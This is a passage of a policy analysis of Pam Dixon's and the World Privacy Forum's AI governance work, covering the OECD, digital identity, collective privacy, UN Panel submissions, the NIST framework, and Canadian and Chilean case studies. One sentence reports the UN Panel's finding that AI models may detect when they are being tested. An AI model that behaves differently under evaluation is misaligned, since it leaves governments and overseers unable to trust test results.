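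The OECD and Dixon nevertheless agree on a good deal. Both think AI policymakers should learn from privacy regulators' decades of experience applying their laws. The OECD is mainly concerned that the AI and privacy communities work separately and use terms such as "fairness", "transparency" and "explainability" differently. It warns that this could leave companies with duplicate or conflicting obligations. Both also treat existing privacy law as already applying to AI, and the OECD describes regulators using it against companies that train AI on personal data.

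The OECD differs more from Kaye and Dixon on how well older rules work for AI. The OECD concludes that AI developments are "mainly compatible" with privacy rules and can even reinforce them. After the 2021 review, the countries that follow the privacy guidelines decided not to amend the basic principles for AI because they considered the technology-neutral wording an advantage. Kaye and Dixon are less confident, writing that some privacy and data rules only a decade old no longer work as well around advanced AI, and that some older models are too narrow. The OECD is also more worried that privacy specialists who lack technical knowledge could hold back innovation by being too cautious.

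Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between a principle and the way it is applied. A principle such as "state your purpose" can still hold for a new technology even when the usual way of applying it no longer works. For instance, a company that trains a general-purpose model may not know all the purposes others will use it for.

### Legal identity and synthetic content

Dixon raised the principle of "do no harm" in the debate on AI-generated fakes at the first Digital Trust Convention, held at the OECD in Paris on 15 November 2024. She spoke on a panel about the scale of the problem. The World Privacy Forum was one of the convention's hosts.

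The case for identity checks is clear from the aims listed in the OECD's *The Digital Trust Convention* (2026). The organisers wanted reliable ways to recognise real people online and give everyone a fair chance to be heard, despite automated accounts run by companies, criminals and states. If one operator can run 10,000 accounts, real people may struggle to compete for attention. Requiring a verified person behind each account would make running that many much harder. Provenance systems address a related problem by attaching a record of origin to a photo or video. If that record included a verified name, viewers could see who was responsible for the content.

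Dixon objected to embedding legal identity in content. In the World Privacy Forum's *Remarks of Pam Dixon at the First Digital Trust Convention* (2024), she warned that provenance systems tied to legal digital identity could lead to misuse and damage trust later. Many people have no choice about holding a legal identity, and many countries limit how others may reuse it. The danger is clearest for someone who films police violence, because a legal name in the file could help the authorities find them.

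Dixon's objection did not extend to social media companies knowing who their account holders are, which she described as a long-standing policy, or to legal identity itself. Two months earlier, she had called legal identity "a public good", while warning that any identity system will eventually be put to new uses.

She instead recommended research that detects manipulation from behaviour, such as accounts repeatedly acting together. This avoids asking every user for identification and suits the problem of the 10,000 accounts, but it is much less useful for establishing whether a single video is genuine. Provenance records, which her objection does not rule out, can help with that by showing which device made a file and how someone edited it, without requiring a legal name.

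Finally, she said that countries need room to find solutions that suit them. Rules designed in the global north may fit badly elsewhere, and she did not want a world divided into "standard makers" and "standard takers". She cited the court-ordered reforms of Aadhaar as an example of the deep changes that digital trust would require. Those reforms changed the infrastructure instead of adding a label to it, but they were slow to arrive, since the ruling came eight years after enrolment began.

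The debate has since moved closer to her concerns. The second convention took place in Montreal in November 2025 and produced a shared statement of direction, the Montreal Memorandum. The OECD scheduled the third for Paris on 4 December 2026, again with the World Privacy Forum as a co-host. Its announced topics included "privacy-protecting digital identities" for individuals and trusted credentials for AI agents. The announcement does not mention Dixon or who chose the topics.

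### Collective privacy

Since 2024 Dixon has developed the point about Māori data into a separate line of research. She presented *Collective Privacy Rights and Data Sovereignty in Indigenous Approaches to Privacy* in Washington on 31 May that year, according to the Privacy Law Scholars Conference (2024). The World Privacy Forum's *WPF paper on collective privacy accepted to Privacy Law Scholar’s Conference* explains that the draft was available only to attendees, as a confidential download.

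Her second paper went beyond Indigenous communities. In the abstract published by the Privacy Law Scholars Conference (2026), Dixon argues that privacy law governs individuals, while AI systems also harm groups and create new groups. For instance, an insurer might use a model that links late-night shopping to more claims, then raise prices for everyone who shops late. Each customer could use their right to see and correct their own data, find no mistakes, and still not learn that the group exists.

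Dixon promises a "governance architecture" for such cases, but the two-sentence abstract does not describe it. Any such system would have to settle who speaks for a group. An Indigenous nation may have its own institutions to decide about data, although a member could disagree with them. Late-night shoppers have no institutions and do not know they are a group, so a regulator would probably have to act for them. The term "collective privacy" can cover both rights held by communities and limits on what companies may infer about people, which are quite different remedies.

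The World Privacy Forum also helped organise a session in Geneva on 10 July 2026 about an Indigenous-run AI health initiative, which the ITU's *Sovereign Health Systems and the Collective Privacy Gap* (2026) lists alongside the Tsleil-Waututh Nation of British Columbia. The listing does not name Dixon as a speaker.

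## Submissions on UN and US frameworks and the case studies behind them

Dixon took the same concern for overlooked communities to the United Nations. In September 2024, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern it. The UN then asked for advice on how the two should work, and Dixon signed the reply from the World Privacy Forum (2025), dated 20 February 2025.

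### What she asked the UN to do

Dixon wanted the Panel's seats spread evenly across the regions and subregions of M49, the UN's standard grouping of countries for statistics. She singled out small island developing states, which the Forum had found in its research on privacy laws to be the most likely to miss out on policy efforts. She called gender parity "essential" and asked for members who understand how organisations use AI, including specialists in metrology, the science of measurement. She also wanted national human rights commissions and academies of science to have a vote on the membership.

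Dixon wanted the Panel to start with baseline guidance for judging whether AI governance tools work, and cited her 2023 review with Kaye as evidence that many might not. She also hoped the Panel would develop a way to carry out technical case studies and impact assessments region by region.

Dixon's main worry about the Dialogue was that prominent experts often represent a whole region. People who do the work there may not know how the UN operates, or may lack the time and money to take part. She proposed holding smaller regional and local dialogues, and mapping countries' AI skills, readiness and experience instead of counting their Nvidia chips.

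Some of these requests need more detail. M49 has five inhabited regions, so an even split of 40 seats would give Oceania, with fewer than 50 million people, as many members as Asia, with more than four billion. Some countries have no independent human rights commission to cast a vote.

In its submission, the Forum also told the UN that it had taken part in the latest update of the OECD AI Principles and "key definitions", a detail missing from the OECD record. This is only the Forum's own account.

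### What the UN set up

The rules for both bodies are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. It publishes one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs, and does not cover military AI. The results match Dixon's requests only in part:

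| Dixon's request | What the UN did |
|---|---|
| Even seats across M49 regions | Asia and Europe have 12 members each, Africa 8, the Americas 7 and Oceania 1 |
| Attention to small island states | Cabo Verde, Saint Kitts and Nevis and Singapore have one member each |
| Gender parity | The resolution asks for gender balance, and nearly half the members are women |
| Experts in implementation and measurement | The resolution asks for expertise in AI and related fields, but reserves no seats |
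| A vote for rights commissions and academies | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints the members |
| Baseline guidance on governance tools | The Panel reviews existing research and may not prescribe policy |
| Regional and local dialogues | The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, in Geneva or New York |

The regional balance is weaker among subregions, which Dixon had also mentioned. Central Asia, Melanesia, Micronesia and Polynesia have no members. Members may also work outside their country of nationality. Alvitta Ottley, listed under Saint Kitts and Nevis, is a professor in St. Louis, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, is at Princeton. They are not the local practitioners Dixon had in mind, though both may know their home countries well. The Panel can still consult local practitioners informally as outside experts.

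Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates. Three UN bodies reviewed them, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, and the Trump administration complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN chose the Panel. Letting outside institutions vote might have eased that complaint, but probably not the administration's larger objection to giving international bodies authority over AI.

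Even the matches are poor evidence that Dixon influenced the outcome. The Compact had promised balanced geographic representation five months before she wrote, and gender balance is a common requirement in UN appointments. The United Nations describes the resolution as the product of broad consultations and negotiations between governments.

Other civil society groups made similar requests. In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Tim Davies later asked the UN to help participants from poorer countries with funding and visas, and to leave decisions to affected communities at the lowest possible level. He also proposed a permanent "Citizens' Track", in which citizens' assemblies around the world would report to the Dialogue. Dixon had asked how the UN could routinely include people who are not prominent, and his proposal is more concrete than her own answer.

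The Panel released its first, preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a full one in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The UN scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 30 Panel members due to attend. Under the resolution, travel support for participants from developing countries depends on voluntary donations, so the financial barrier Dixon described remains.

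### Local cases or the frontier

Dixon's most distinctive advice to the two bodies was to start from local cases rather than respond to each of AI's rapid cycles. A body that responds to every cycle, she argued, will end up serving "the wealthiest economies". In Mozambique, for instance, building health datasets for AI is a high priority, and an account of how people there did it could help other countries with the same need. Local cases could also cover new technology. Elsewhere the priority might be AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, and a case study from there could help countries that encounter agents later.

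However, the case for watching the frontier is strong, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contains much of it. The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to act, but by the time they have it, acting may be too late. It cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At the slower rate, a case study that takes two years to appear describes systems that could handle tasks only about a tenth as long as current systems can, and at the faster rate, only one sixty-fourth as long.

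A local office also cannot detect some risks. The Panel reports that AI models may detect when someone is testing them, and that governments mostly see the test data developers choose to share. Poorer countries have particular reason to want advance warning because models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data, and safeguards may miss local threats such as scams on East African mobile-money services. Few of these countries could study the most advanced models themselves.

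But the Panel's findings also support Dixon. It found that evidence on AI's effects comes disproportionately from rich, English-speaking settings. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease, and it saved patients' sight because a care network was already there to treat them. Among young US workers in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. Benchmark scores could not have predicted the benefit to patients in India or the different employment effects in the US and Denmark.

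Dixon's priority therefore suits the Dialogue, where governments compare experience, better than the Panel, which is one of the few sources of independent advice on frontier AI that many countries have. Her dismissal of chip counts also goes a little too far. The Panel agrees that access to technology is not enough, but it considers computing power within a country's borders increasingly important for autonomy. The OECD plans to publish an interactive index in late 2026 covering talent, adoption and policy as well as investment, which is closer to the map she wanted.

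The Panel reached a conclusion about governance tools much like Dixon's. It found dozens of instruments in use, but wrote that they are fragmented and rarely measure "real-world effectiveness". Its mandate lets it report that problem, but not set the standards she hoped would fix it.

### The NIST framework and the comments under Executive Order 14110

Dixon had already raised the problem with NIST, the US standards institute. In January 2023, NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a hospital that buys software to rank emergency patients would first make someone responsible for it, then work out which patients it might misjudge, test its error rates for them, and decide whether to fix, restrict or drop it.

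The World Privacy Forum mainly builds on this framework. Its definition of an AI governance tool uses three of the four functions, and its comments to NIST quote the framework on "off-label use". NIST was writing about AI systems trained in one domain and adapted for another, while the Forum applies the term to the methods used to check those systems. The extension is reasonable, but it does not mean NIST shares the Forum's criticism of SHAP and LIME. The Forum's point matters most for the "measure" function, because the hospital could follow every step and still rely on a misleading metric.

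The comments answered a request that NIST published on 21 December 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed that October, had given the agency new duties on AI safety, synthetic content and global standards. Dixon signed the 25-page response, which asked NIST to do three things about governance tools:

- help build environments for testing them
- lead the development of standards by consensus
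- write guidelines for evaluating them throughout their use

Most of the evidence came from the 2023 review, including its miscount of national government tools.

In the newer section on synthetic content, Dixon wrote that the Forum knew of no watermark that was reliable on its own. She also supported NIST's decision to leave out "retrieval", a method in which an AI company stores everything its model writes and compares suspicious text with the archive. Retrieval can catch text paraphrased to evade other detectors, but the company has to keep a record of its users' private exchanges. She warned that deepfake detectors can be less accurate for some racial groups, and that some provenance systems attach identifying data even to protected health information.

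Dixon also accused some groups developing provenance standards of failing to include everyone affected or to manage conflicts of interest properly. She did not name the groups, so the accusation is hard to assess.

She wanted NIST to check local data protection law before starting work on global standards. A standard that relies on web scraping, for example, should not go ahead in a country that bans scraping. She also asked for strong Indigenous representation and recommended New Zealand's approach, in which officials assessing an algorithm consider how it will affect Māori communities and who governs their data.

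President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the mandate behind NIST's request. The framework survived because NIST had issued it before the order and organisations use it voluntarily. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, changes that would not provide the testing Dixon had requested.

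The World Privacy Forum (2024) continued its work with NIST by joining more than 200 organisations in the agency's AI Safety Institute Consortium, according to its press release. In its later comments on the Action Plan, it urged the government to keep supporting the consortium. In June 2025, the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Canada's impact assessments

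By the time Dixon wrote to the UN, she could cite evidence from people who used governance tools. In *AI Governance on the Ground*, which Dixon edited, Kaye (2024) studied Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, required by federal rules since April 2019. Officials answer questions about a system's design, data, type of decision and likely effects, and each answer earns points. Using personal data, for example, adds to the total, and a higher total means a higher risk level and stricter requirements.

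Kaye interviewed William Tao, an immigration lawyer whose clients are subject to systems the assessment covers, and two officials who oversee the assessment. The officials had revised the questions and scoring several times. In 2023 they added an analysis of effects by gender, age and other characteristics. They said assessments were better when lawyers and subject specialists worked on them alongside technical staff, but agencies did not have to consult their team.

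Tao's experience is the best evidence that the process can be useful. The immigration department published the added analysis for a tool that sorts applications to a youth work programme. Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised people. Tao had never expected to see such a document, and earlier requests for similar ones had mostly failed.

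The study shows that an assessment can reveal how a government system works, but not that the risk scores are accurate. An official who helps run the process judged that quality had improved, and Kaye did not rescore any assessments. Canadian agencies had published only 22 assessments by then, nearly half of them about immigration systems, so the benefit to Tao may not extend to other departments. People in countries that keep such assessments secret would not benefit in this way.

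### Chile's bidding rules

The second study, also titled *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) and edited by Dixon, looked at how Chile's social security agency, SUSESO, buys AI. SUSESO decides appeals about medical leave, mostly from people on lower incomes who may need the money for food and bills. Around 80 staff handled some 200,000 claims in a year. The agency sought one contractor to build a model that would speed up decisions and another to audit an existing model for mental health claims.

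It had to use a bidding template that the state purchasing body, ChileCompra, introduced in December 2022. Kaye interviewed Rodrigo Moya, who manages both projects, and spoke to a researcher at GobLab, the university group that helped evaluate the models. Moya said the template gave price and competition more weight than responsible-AI criteria. In a hypothetical tender where price is worth 50 points and bias testing 10, a bidder who leads by 15 points on price can score nothing on bias testing and still win.

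Moya still thought the template had worked in some ways. It made suppliers analyse and document the effects of their systems, helped him explain the issue to finance staff, and pushed him to spend time on ethics despite his deadlines. Its largest gap was the role of human staff. He worried that colleagues would use a good fairness score to justify fully automated decisions, even though a low error rate could still leave some people without income.

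The evaluators used the "Disparate Impact Ratio", the same calculation that underlies the four-fifths rule, which Kaye and Dixon had criticised a year earlier. Kaye does not discuss the connection or report whether the evaluators applied the 80% threshold.

This is mainly one manager's account of two purchases, and the model for medical leave was not yet in use. Moya is also one of the main speakers in the follow-up podcast, World Privacy Forum's *Why Rodrigo Moya Changed His Mind about Chile’s AI Governance Tool*, so the episode does not independently confirm his account. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025) describes another difficulty. Many suppliers, including large ones, were unfamiliar with the ethical requirements, and the project's team had to produce guides and invest in training.

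Most public purchasing probably involves a tension between price and other criteria, but other buyers may not balance them as Chile did. Chile's balance lasted only until December 2023, when ChileCompra withdrew the template to adapt it to a new procurement law. It published optional guidance in the meantime.

### Kaye's comparison of three countries

In her sole-authored conference paper, *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, Kaye (2025) compared how organisations use governance tools in Canada, Chile and Singapore. She concluded that developers should assess tools before releasing them, but that some flaws may appear only when people use them. Moya's concern about automation is a good example, since a laboratory test of a fairness metric would not show how managers might use a reassuring score.

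This qualifies the approach Dixon urged on NIST. Testing environments can catch an unstable explanation method, but they need follow-up in the offices that use the tools. Evidence from three countries is enough to show that such problems occur, but not how often. All three have governments or regulators that already publish AI governance tools, so the comparison is a weak guide to places like Mozambique, where the immediate task may be to build the data. The many additional local studies Dixon calls for would help, especially if researchers asked the same core questions in each country. The Canadian and Chilean studies used different core questions, so their results are difficult to compare directly.
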